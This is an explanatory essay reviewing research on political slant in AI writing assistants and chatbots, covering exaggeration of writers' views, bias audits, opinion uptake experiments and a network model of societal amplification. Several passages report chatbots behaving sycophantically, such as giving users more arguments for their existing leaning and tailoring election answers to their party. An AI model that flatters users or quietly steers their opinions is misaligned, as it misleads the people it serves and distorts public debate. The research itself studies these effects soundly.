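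The editing models tended to push tweets on a topic in one direction, whereas here people on both sides seemed more extreme. In other respects, AI help made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded very sure gained 2.6.

The distortion was much smaller when the writer supplied more material. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on 100-point scales, it averaged 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating from the writer and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. It hardly varied by company, with the three models averaging between 8.6 and 8.8 points. Röttger and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the developers all train their models on what human raters like.

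Writers welcomed the idea of AI making their writing seem clearer, rating it 80.8 out of 100 on average, but gave only 35 to the idea of it making their political opinions seem more extreme. A follow-up study with 669 new writers tested whether people accepted the paragraphs because they didn't know about the exaggeration. Some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. Neither this warning nor versions that mentioned clearer writing reliably changed how often writers edited the text or preferred it.

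The study could have missed a small effect, because between 154 and 185 writers saw each version. The warning was also general, so the result isn't evidence against software that highlights each sentence it has exaggerated.

### Removing half of the exaggeration

In their third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to make the models exaggerate writers' positions less. They recruited 769 writers and gave the models only bullet points, which had produced the strongest exaggeration in the main study. Without intervention, AI help made these writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. In a 113-word instruction, the team then described the problem, explained that most writers disliked it and asked the models to preserve the writer's position. With the instruction, the effect was 6.2 points, and the difference was too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

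The other method, reranking, worked better. A model writes several drafts and a separate system picks one. The team trained two scoring models on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicts where a draft will seem to stand on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other uses the writer's bullet points to predict where her own paragraph would have seemed to stand. For each of ten drafts, the system calculates how much further from the midpoint the draft is than the writer:

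δ = |draft − 50| − |own paragraph − 50|

A positive δ means the draft seems more extreme than the writer's own paragraph. The system calculates a penalty for each draft by multiplying the size of δ by 0.688 if δ is positive and by 0.448 if it is negative, then picks the draft with the lowest penalty. Suppose the union organiser's own paragraph about the minimum wage would read as 70. Drafts that read as 82, 74 and 65 have δ values of 12, 4 and −5, so their penalties are 8.3, 2.8 and 2.2. The system picks the draft at 65, although the one at 74 is closer to her position.

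The correction weights each kind of distortion by how many writers objected to it, and more of them minded seeming extreme than seeming moderate. The correction therefore has a preference of its own, though that preference came from a survey of writers.

Reranking reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, or by 54.6%. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the paragraphs had also lost some of what people liked. The AI's boosts to confidence and clarity both shrank by about 27%, and its boost to how knowledgeable the writer seemed shrank by 17%.

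### Is the trade-off permanent?

Writers who seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (correlation 0.60), clearer (0.52) and, to a lesser degree, more knowledgeable (0.28). Reranking removed more of AI's effect on the qualities that correlated more strongly with extremeness.

The organiser could open her letter with "The council must raise the wage now" or "I think the council should probably raise the wage". The first sounds surer but also more radical. A system that chooses the second to avoid exaggerating her position will make her seem less sure of it.

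Some of the slant may be permanent because it comes from how people read. If readers treat confident prose as a sign of strong views, a better model can't change that. But confidence explains only about 36% of the variation in extremeness, so there must be many paragraphs that are both confident and moderate, such as one that begins "The council should raise the wage to $13.50 and no further."

The reranking system chose among ten drafts solely by how extreme they seemed, so it did not select for clarity. Developers could score several qualities together. They could also make the scoring more accurate, since the predictions from bullet points were off by 9.3 points on average, more than the exaggeration they were meant to correct. Röttger and colleagues found that larger scoring models and more training data both helped. The entanglement therefore looks more like a trade-off in present systems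 than a law, although nobody has yet shown how far developers can reduce it.

### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether the distorted impressions affect what readers do. In a game with real money, 802 readers received 20p per round and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. They were told that the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56p more when the writer had used AI. In the final study, 7,996 readers stated their position on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did.

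Both advantages were larger when AI had distorted the writer's image more. Readers gave 2.49p more and moved 2.87 points further when distortion was high, but gave only 0.58p more when it was low, where AI had no detectable advantage in persuasion. This suggests that a less distorting assistant would also be less persuasive.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers did not assign distortion at random. They selected the 200 pairs of paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 where it had changed them least. Since AI distorts weak writing more than strong writing, the high-distortion group probably contains many poor human paragraphs, which are easy to beat on persuasiveness. A better test would compare ordinary and reranked drafts made from the same bullet points.

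### Why the 2026 audits disagree

Audits examine what chatbots produce when there may be no human draft to compare with. Several audits from 2026 seem to contradict one another. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a test by The Washington Post, which put political questions developed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford to leading models. The Post counted whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both. Business Today gives these figures:

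| Chatbot | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Grok | 40% | 27% | 33% |

ChatGPT gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. If one answer makes up 3% of the total, the test had about 30 questions, so the gap between Grok's 40% and 33% is about two answers. That is very weak evidence for the Post's conclusion that even Grok leans left, but ChatGPT's lean is too large to dismiss this way.

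Grok and Gemini both lean left by a net seven points (the left-leaning share minus the right-leaning share). But Gemini included both sides in nearly every answer, while Grok usually gave only one, and which one varied. Someone who asked Grok a single question would probably see only one side.

A much larger audit in Sweden found no clear party preference. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals from popular Swedish voting guides, such as introducing an aviation tax, with 77 writing tasks and with neutral, positive and negative wordings. They sent the resulting 24,717 requests to six models, then compared the position in each of the 148,302 texts they collected with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

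The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others, and Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. The six models' shared nearest party doesn't count as six independent pieces of evidence, because they all wrote about the same issues and had probably learned from much of the same text.

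The findings disagree partly because the Post asked questions, while the Swedish team requested essays, social media posts and other texts. They also classified responses differently. A text that sets out both sides of the aviation tax and then opposes it would count as two-sided in the Post's test but negative in the Swedish one. A Danish team that used direct questions reached a harsher verdict than the Swedish team. According to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the Danish team asked models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests and concluded that chatbots are biased and unsuitable for political advice.

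The political middle also varies between countries. In the United States, an answer that only gives arguments against the death penalty is left-leaning. In Sweden, no parliamentary party campaigns to bring the death penalty back, so the same answer would express a consensus. A chatbot's answers could therefore lean left by the Post's standard and still be near the centre of Swedish politics. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) makes the more limited claim that the models often end up somewhere near the middle of Swedish politics.

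Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a model may be neutral on a general left–right scale and still use pro-environmental language on climate and tough language on gang crime. Voters who care mainly about one of these issues would not get neutral help from it.

The country and language behind a model may matter too. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues in *npj Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that models tend to reflect the prevailing ideology where their developers are based. The Swedish results don't fit this pattern well. The American models Claude and Gemini had similar profiles to France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, while the two that stood out, ChatGPT and Grok, both come from American companies. This may be because Swedish disputes over taxes and schools have little to do with politics in the developers' home countries. Bruinsma and colleagues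 also cite earlier findings that models give inconsistent answers across languages, so results from an English test may not hold in Swedish.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) reports a Princeton audit that, unlike these audits, used people's own accounts, in which a chatbot may remember earlier conversations. In the last days before the 2026 American midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states let a browser extension ask election questions through their accounts. The extension sent every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The researchers repeated the questions because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, and they wanted to measure how much more the answers differed when the memory setting changed.

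With memory on, ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. On a seven-point scale of slant, answers with and without memory differed by about 0.1 points more than two answers without memory differed from each other. The difference in slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The figures are preliminary, and two AI models scored the answers.

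These shifts, like sycophantic answers, would tend to cancel out when averaged across Democrats and Republicans, so an audit that measures only the average slant could miss them. Turning memory off would remove this slant, but users would have to explain their circumstances again in every conversation.

### What removal costs

How hard it is to remove a slant depends on who is removing it. X could delete a guideline with almost no effort, and would lose something only if it wanted the answers that the guideline produced. Writers can more than halve the average distortion by giving the model a full paragraph to rewrite instead of a rating, but then they have to write the paragraph, which many of them wanted to avoid.

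Reranking has a disadvantage for the developer, because fewer people prefer the result, but that drop in preference may help public debate. If people used the AI's paragraph only when they preferred it to their own, and the paragraphs they chose were as exaggerated as the rest, 58.9% of paragraphs would carry 7.4 points of exaggeration without reranking, an average of 4.4 points across all writers. With reranking, 48.8% would carry 3.4 points, an average of 1.7. The total exaggeration would fall by about 62%, more than the 54.6% reduction in the AI's own text.

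Röttger and colleagues designed reranking so that developers could also use it against other distortions, including, in principle, the slant towards one side of an issue. They tested it only on extremeness, so its effect on that slant is unknown. They also doubt that companies will have much reason to try it while users prefer the more distorting assistant. A company that adopted it alone would risk losing users to a rival whose drafts still made them sound more confident.

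## Do people take on the values in AI text?

A slanted draft may change its sender's opinions as well as her letter. To measure this effect, called uptake, researchers usually let some people use a system that leans one way while others use a different system or none, and then ask everyone for an opinion or a choice. Röttger and colleagues ran a similar test on readers, whose opinions shifted slightly more after AI-assisted paragraphs than after human ones. People who use a system themselves may shift even more, because they spend longer with its text and often put their names to it.

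### Writing

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. Using instructions the writers couldn't see, the researchers had the model argue that social media is good for society when helping half of these writers, and that it is bad when helping the rest. They had to repeat the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to go along with people who argued strongly for the opposite view. An ordinary assistant isn't reminded this way, so it would probably abandon its slant more often.

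People who wrote with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, since the people who finished fastest leaned furthest towards the assistant's view. But people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences, still leaned about half as far as the fastest group.

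In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). The critical assistant moved people 0.19 standard deviations the other way. With a shift of 0.2, a randomly chosen assisted writer would be closer to the assistant's side than a randomly chosen unassisted writer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no shift.

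The posts shifted by 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the writers' opinions, so anyone who read only the posts would have overestimated how much the assistant had persuaded the writers. Most writers did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 30% of those who disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, and they deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues addressed both problems in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people and registered their plans in advance.

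*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favor of testing as they typed, and a third group read the model's arguments as a list before they began. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading the list changed people's views less than writing with the suggestions did.

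In the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assisted writers' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

Since the list contained the same arguments as the suggestions, the information in those arguments can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci mentions three other explanations. Suppose a resident's letter about the minimum wage contains two sentences about lost jobs that her AI assistant suggested. She may adjust her opinion to match what she has written, conclude from her own letter that she must be worried about jobs, or find those arguments the easiest to recall.

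About 30% of the assisted writers in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions still ended up closer to the assistant's side than the control group's did. This group should have contained more opponents of testing than the control group, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions. The result fits the third explanation best, although a writer can also borrow an idea without accepting the words.

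### Learning

In both of those experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested a slant that nobody had asked for. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about two events, the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team had told only to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries deliberately framed as liberal or conservative. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

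The readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the team scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

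GPT-4o's default summaries moved readers half as far as its deliberately liberal ones. They did so without any false statements, and the summaries of the minimum wage dispute could have done the same. By default, the model also tended to give other events a liberal framing, including anti-union protests and race riots.

But Wikipedia's articles also embody values, so comparing the two sources doesn't show which was further from neutral. The default effect is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries made no detectable difference in any group, while the liberal framing had an effect in all three. Either the groups were too small to show the default effect, or the overall difference is partly due to chance.

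The readers were also adults who saw two short texts once. A pupil may work with an AI tutor for years and usually knows less about the subject. The premise that pupils learn what is normal from how a teacher presents it may well hold for AI tutors, but this experiment supports it only indirectly.

### Political decisions

Larger shifts appeared when people discussed a decision with a slanted chatbot. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant played a city's mayor and divided leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed their first plan to a chatbot, discussed its comments and settled on a final plan. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neither.

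Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave more to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and welfare's by 3.4, mostly at the expense of public safety. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one stressed a more equitable society.

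The task made it easy for the chatbot to influence people's decisions. The city was imaginary, participants lost nothing by following the advice, and 48% of them asked the chatbot for its opinion of the budget. A council member with a real budget would also hear from her colleagues and the people whose services she was about to cut.

In another task, the same people learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On two policies that liberals usually support, even the chatbot without a deliberate slant moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The chatbot may have had an unintended slant, or people may have liked the policies once they learned about them. Fisher and colleagues had no group that learned about the topics from another source, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

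A change in someone's values doesn't always change their views on policy. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested one model given a deontological outlook, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and another given a utilitarian outlook, which judges acts by their results. Each model strengthened its own outlook in the people who talked to it. The deontological shift made people more negative about a range of new policies, but the utilitarian shift had no significant effect on their policy views.

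### Ordinary advice

Chatbots aren't usually told to take a side, and results for ordinary ones are more mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a pool of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one told to be more sycophantic, and some to nobody.

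Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it pulled people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If people simply adopted the slant of what they read, those who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart, which is what 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted. The more sycophantic version pulled people's choices together less, but it didn't push them apart compared with those of people who had no chatbot.

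This is probably because the chatbot also raised points that people had overlooked. Someone inclined to keep all the money may hear three reasons to keep it and one to share it, and the reason to share may be new to her. People's answers also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. This is good news about sycophancy, but the chatbot's effect was not neutral, since it also changed people's choices in tasks with no correct answer.

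Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no detectable effect of AI advice on a decision about real money. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with no one. Participants rated the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet those who consulted it gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

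The study was too small to show that the chatbot had no effect. The £4.60 gap between the chatbot group and the group without advice is about 0.19 standard deviations, the same size as one of the shifts that Jakesch and colleagues detected with a much larger sample. The reported figures are compatible with any effect from a £10 decrease in donations to a £1 increase.

The results rule out only a large rise in donations, which is what would have happened if people had adopted the model's own preference. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the £97, it gave all of it to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model had accommodated its users before they could adopt anything from it. Tsirtsis and colleagues likewise found that a model's stated opinions were a poor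 guide to how it edited other people's posts.

People may also judge advice by its reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. It also cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These are self-reports, and people who remember good advice may wrongly remember following it.

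### Does it help to know about the slant?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues told some writers about the assistant's bias before they began and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of writers who were told nothing, although the researchers had expected a warning to protect people. Röttger and colleagues' pop-up warning also failed, as it did not make writers edit exaggerated paragraphs more often.

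In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot noticed for themselves that it was biased, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Only about a hundred people noticed the bias, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

The same experiment offers some evidence that knowing about AI helps people resist its influence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their views less on the topics that conservatives support. But the difference was clear in only this comparison and borderline in two others, out of about a dozen that the researchers could have made, so it may be due to chance. People who think they know a lot about AI may also be more confident or better informed in general, which could explain the difference instead.

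One kind of warning apparently does work. In the experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a message told some Americans that the model they were about to talk to favored the party they opposed. As the title reports, a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. A writer who hears that an assistant supports the other party, not just that it may be biased, knows which way to correct for the bias and has a motive to resist it. But she may then dismiss accurate information along with the slant.

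Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete experiments, writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. This is a sensible way to preserve one's own ideas, but there is little evidence that it would prevent a shift in opinion. The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' study had written a complete budget before the chatbot commented on it, and they still changed it.

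Clearly labelling the AI's contribution may not be enough either. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of a biased algorithm, which the researchers had introduced as an AI trained for the task. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed theirs about a third of the time. But judging a dozen faces at a glance is difficult, and few people care much about getting it right. Someone who has campaigned for a higher minimum wage for ten years has more reason to keep their view when a chatbot gives a different one.

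### Deliberate and accidental slant

One fair objection to the structural claim is that the clearest shifts come from models that researchers slanted on purpose. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Ordinary models are rarely so one-sided, and some tests of them have found no effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models did not change people's attitudes to four highly polarised political issues, but that models instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

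Deliberate slant is still useful for measuring uptake, because researchers can detect a shift in opinion more easily when the slant is strong. If a draft 30 points from a writer's position moves her by six points, her uptake is a fifth. At the same uptake, a draft five points away would move her by one point. It is uncertain whether uptake stays the same for milder drafts. People might accept a mild slant completely because they don't notice it, or ignore it because it gives them little to think about.

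A one-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale is very hard to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Several of the studies that found no effect had a few hundred participants or fewer in each group. They are good evidence that ordinary chatbots don't change people's minds dramatically, but they were too small to rule out a slight change.

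Shu and colleagues come closest to directly comparing accidental and deliberate slant, because their default and liberal summaries came from the same model and described the same events. The accidental slant in the default summaries had half the effect of the deliberate slant in the liberal ones. If that ratio were typical, it would be surprisingly high for a slant nobody intended. But it comes from two episodes of American history and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

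### How long a shift lasts

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task but not weeks after. Dolan reports that nobody yet knows whether the shift persists or grows with repeated use. Fisher and colleagues also measured only immediate effects.

There is evidence that AI can change minds for longer when its designers want it to. Shu and colleagues cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reports that conversations with a chatbot led people to doubt conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted. But that chatbot was trying to refute a belief the person held and was discussing with it, whereas someone offered a few suggested phrases for a letter has much less to remember.

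Even a shift that fades can matter to someone who uses an assistant regularly. Suppose each letter moves a writer by two points and half of any shift fades before she writes the next one. She will be two points from her original position after the first letter, three after the second and 3.5 after the third, approaching a limit of four. In general, the limit is s/(1 − r), where s is the effect of one letter and r is the share of the shift that remains when she writes the next. If nine-tenths remained each time, the limit would be 20 points, though she would stop earlier if she reached the assistant's position.

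The size of a lasting influence therefore depends heavily on r, which none of the writing experiments measured. Research on older media suggests that repeated exposure to a slant can change how people vote. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News, an American channel with a conservative slant, persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican after its launch in 1996. However, those viewers had chosen to watch a news channel, whereas many people use a chatbot mainly for recipes and emails.

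### Whether "inevitably" is justified

The structural claim is about value injection, which can happen even if nobody changes their mind. When people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant, their posts conveyed its opinion to readers whether or not the writers had come to share it. For communication, "inevitably" is therefore close to true, provided that the system leans consistently and many people use it. It isn't true of every writer, since one in four of Jakesch and colleagues' assisted writers accepted no suggestions, although even they may have picked up some ideas.

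It is too strong to say that people take on the opinions in AI text. The favorable assistant raised by ten percentage points the share of people who called social media good, so most people would probably have given the same answer without it. In the donation experiment, an adviser that people trusted and liked produced no detectable change, and standard models didn't change people's views on polarised issues.

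Some people are more susceptible than others to an assistant's slant. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar law, has no other source at hand and lets the assistant write her opinion is likely to adopt part of it, while an experienced campaigner who uses the assistant to shorten a leaflet probably won't. Strong public controversy may not protect people, since writers' views shifted in Williams-Ceci's second experiment on a group of topics that included the death penalty. However, their assistant argued for one side throughout, which is stronger pressure than most people will face from their own software.

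## Do small shifts add up across a society?

People pass their opinions on. For example, an AI system edits a man's post supporting a higher minimum wage, making it slightly more favorable. His neighbor reads it, becomes slightly more supportive of the idea, and writes her own post, which the same system also edits. Each step may be too small for an experiment to detect, but the total could still be large if people change their initial opinions easily and most of what they read has passed through the same system.

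Nobody has observed this process from start to finish in a real population, so Tsirtsis and colleagues studied it in a mathematical model. They built on a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Other researchers have tested the older model in experiments with people and on real events, including the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but not with an AI system mediating between people.

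### The opinion model

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, everybody has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). In each round, a person averages her original opinion with what she hears from the people who influence her:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is her original opinion. Her stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight she gives to her original opinion. If λᵢ is 0.3, other people supply the remaining 70% of her new opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, so her shares add up to 1. Person j's opinion, as she perceives it, is yⱼ(t).

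Without AI, people perceive each other's opinions correctly, so yⱼ(t) equals xⱼ(t). Tsirtsis and colleagues put an AI system between the two, which might edit j's post or explain it to i. In the simplest version, the system changes an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is the system's neutral point, the opinion it leaves unchanged and towards which it pulls all others. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a post by someone at 0.5 reads like 0.54, and a post by someone at 0.9 reads like 0.86.

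When we combine the two formulas, a person with a stubbornness of 0.3 forms each new opinion by giving 30% of the weight to her original opinion, 56% to what other people actually think and 14% to the neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI system to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everyone in the network.

### From one edit to a long-run shift

We can calculate what happens to the average opinion if we assume that everyone is equally stubborn, so a single λ applies to all, and that the influence matrix W is doubly stochastic. This second assumption means that the attention each person gives adds up to 1, and so does the attention each person receives. Nobody then has more overall influence than anybody else, as in a network of friends where each pair influence each other equally.

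Under these assumptions, the average of what people hear equals the average of what people express. Let x̄ be the average original opinion and X the average at which the population settles. Since X no longer changes from one round to the next,

X = λx̄ + (1 − λ)[mX + (1 − m)ν]

Subtracting x̄ from both sides and solving for the difference gives

X − x̄ = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − x̄)

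The last part, (1 − m)(ν − x̄), is the one-off bias, which is the average change if the system edits everyone's original opinion once and nobody talks afterwards. Conversation multiplies that bias by the fraction in front of it.

With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, ν = 0.7 and x̄ = 0.5, the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or four points on a 100-point scale. The long-run shift is this bias multiplied by 0.7/0.44 (about 1.59), which is about 0.064. Most of the shift happens in the first three rounds, as the average rises from 0.5 to 0.528, 0.544 and then 0.552. It eventually settles at about 0.564.

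The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are. With the same AI system and the same starting average:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Factor | Long-run shift | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.033 | 0.533 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.064 | 0.564 |
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.129 | 0.629 |

Conversation therefore amplifies a slant only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which here means that people give less than about 44% of the weight to their original opinions. However easily people change their minds, the average opinion can't pass the neutral point, because an edit never pulls anyone beyond it.

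The formula implies that when developers reduce the one-off bias, the long-run shift falls by a smaller proportion. If they raise m from 0.8 to 0.95, they cut the one-off bias by three quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01. But the factor rises to 2.09, because people hear more of each other's real opinions and so pass on more of what earlier edits changed. The long-run shift therefore falls by only two thirds, to 0.021. That is still a large improvement, and it supports the argument that reducing a slant is worthwhile even if nobody can remove it.

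### When the average doesn't move

As long as people listen to each other at all, the formula gives a shift of zero in only two cases. Either m = 1, so the AI system changes nothing, or ν = x̄, so its neutral point equals the population's present average. A developer who can't achieve the first might aim for the second by tuning the system on each issue until it matches public opinion.

Such a system would still affect people. Suppose a town has two equal camps, at 0.3 and 0.7 on the minimum wage, whose members listen only to their own side. Without AI, both camps stay where they are. With a neutral point of 0.5 and the earlier values of λ and m, the camps move to 0.364 and 0.636. The average is still 0.5, but the gap between the camps shrinks by about a third. Some people would welcome that, and others would say the town has lost part of a real disagreement.

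The system would also favor whatever most people already think. If new evidence about jobs later raised the average original opinion to 0.6 while the neutral point stayed at 0.5, opinion would settle at about 0.568, so the AI system would have cancelled nearly a third of the change. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep measuring opinion on every issue and adjust the system each time. Even then, anyone trying to persuade the public would find their posts pulled towards the view they were arguing against.

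This result supports the structural claim within the model, since any system that alters opinions either moves the average or keeps it from moving. But the result covers only systems that pull everyone towards one point. The assistants that Röttger and colleagues tested tended to make writers on both sides seem more extreme. A system that did this equally to both sides could widen the gap between them without moving the average.

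### People who don't use AI

People who write all their own posts still read posts that the AI system has edited. If only a fraction of the population uses the system, and users and non-users mix evenly, the formula still works with (1 − m) multiplied by that fraction. With 60% of people using it and the other numbers unchanged, the average settles at about 0.544 instead of 0.564. Users and non-users move equally far because both read the same mixture of edited and unedited posts.

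In this model, a person who gives up AI lowers everyone's shift a little, but her own no more than anyone else's. Real users would probably shift more than non-users, because experiments on writing have found that a draft can affect the person who signs it, and the model leaves this effect out. A non-user whose friends all write without AI would also encounter less AI-edited text, though her friends may have encountered a lot of it.

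### The simulation on Twitter's network

The formula doesn't fit real networks exactly, because some accounts have far more followers than others and actual edits don't follow a straight line. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore simulated the process on part of Twitter's network, with 81,306 users and nearly 1.8 million follower links. They based the AI's effect on the edits that Gemma 3 12B had made to real posts and arguments in their editing experiment.

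Each simulated user had an original opinion near 0.25 or near 0.75. Over 100 rounds, the AI edited every post by some randomly chosen users and none of anyone else's. In one set of runs, 40% of users initially supported abortion rights. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the opposing side, but as more people used AI, it moved towards the supporting side, the direction of Gemma's slant. The shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the slightly smaller camp.

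With 60% of people using AI, the long-run shift on abortion was up to about nine times the one-off bias, the maximum over many settings. At that ratio, a one-off bias of half a point on a 100-point scale would produce a long-run shift of four and a half points. In the simple formula, the ratio can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is stubbornness. This limit is 2.3 when λ is 0.3 and 9 when λ is 0.1. A ratio near nine therefore suggests either that people barely hold on to their first opinions or that the network's shape and the irregular edits strongly affect the result.

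The simulation uses a real network, but the opinions and stubbornness values are invented. Nobody has compared the predicted shift with one in an actual population. The simulation also leaves out newspapers, elections and everything else that might change people's minds, and it gives everybody the same AI system.

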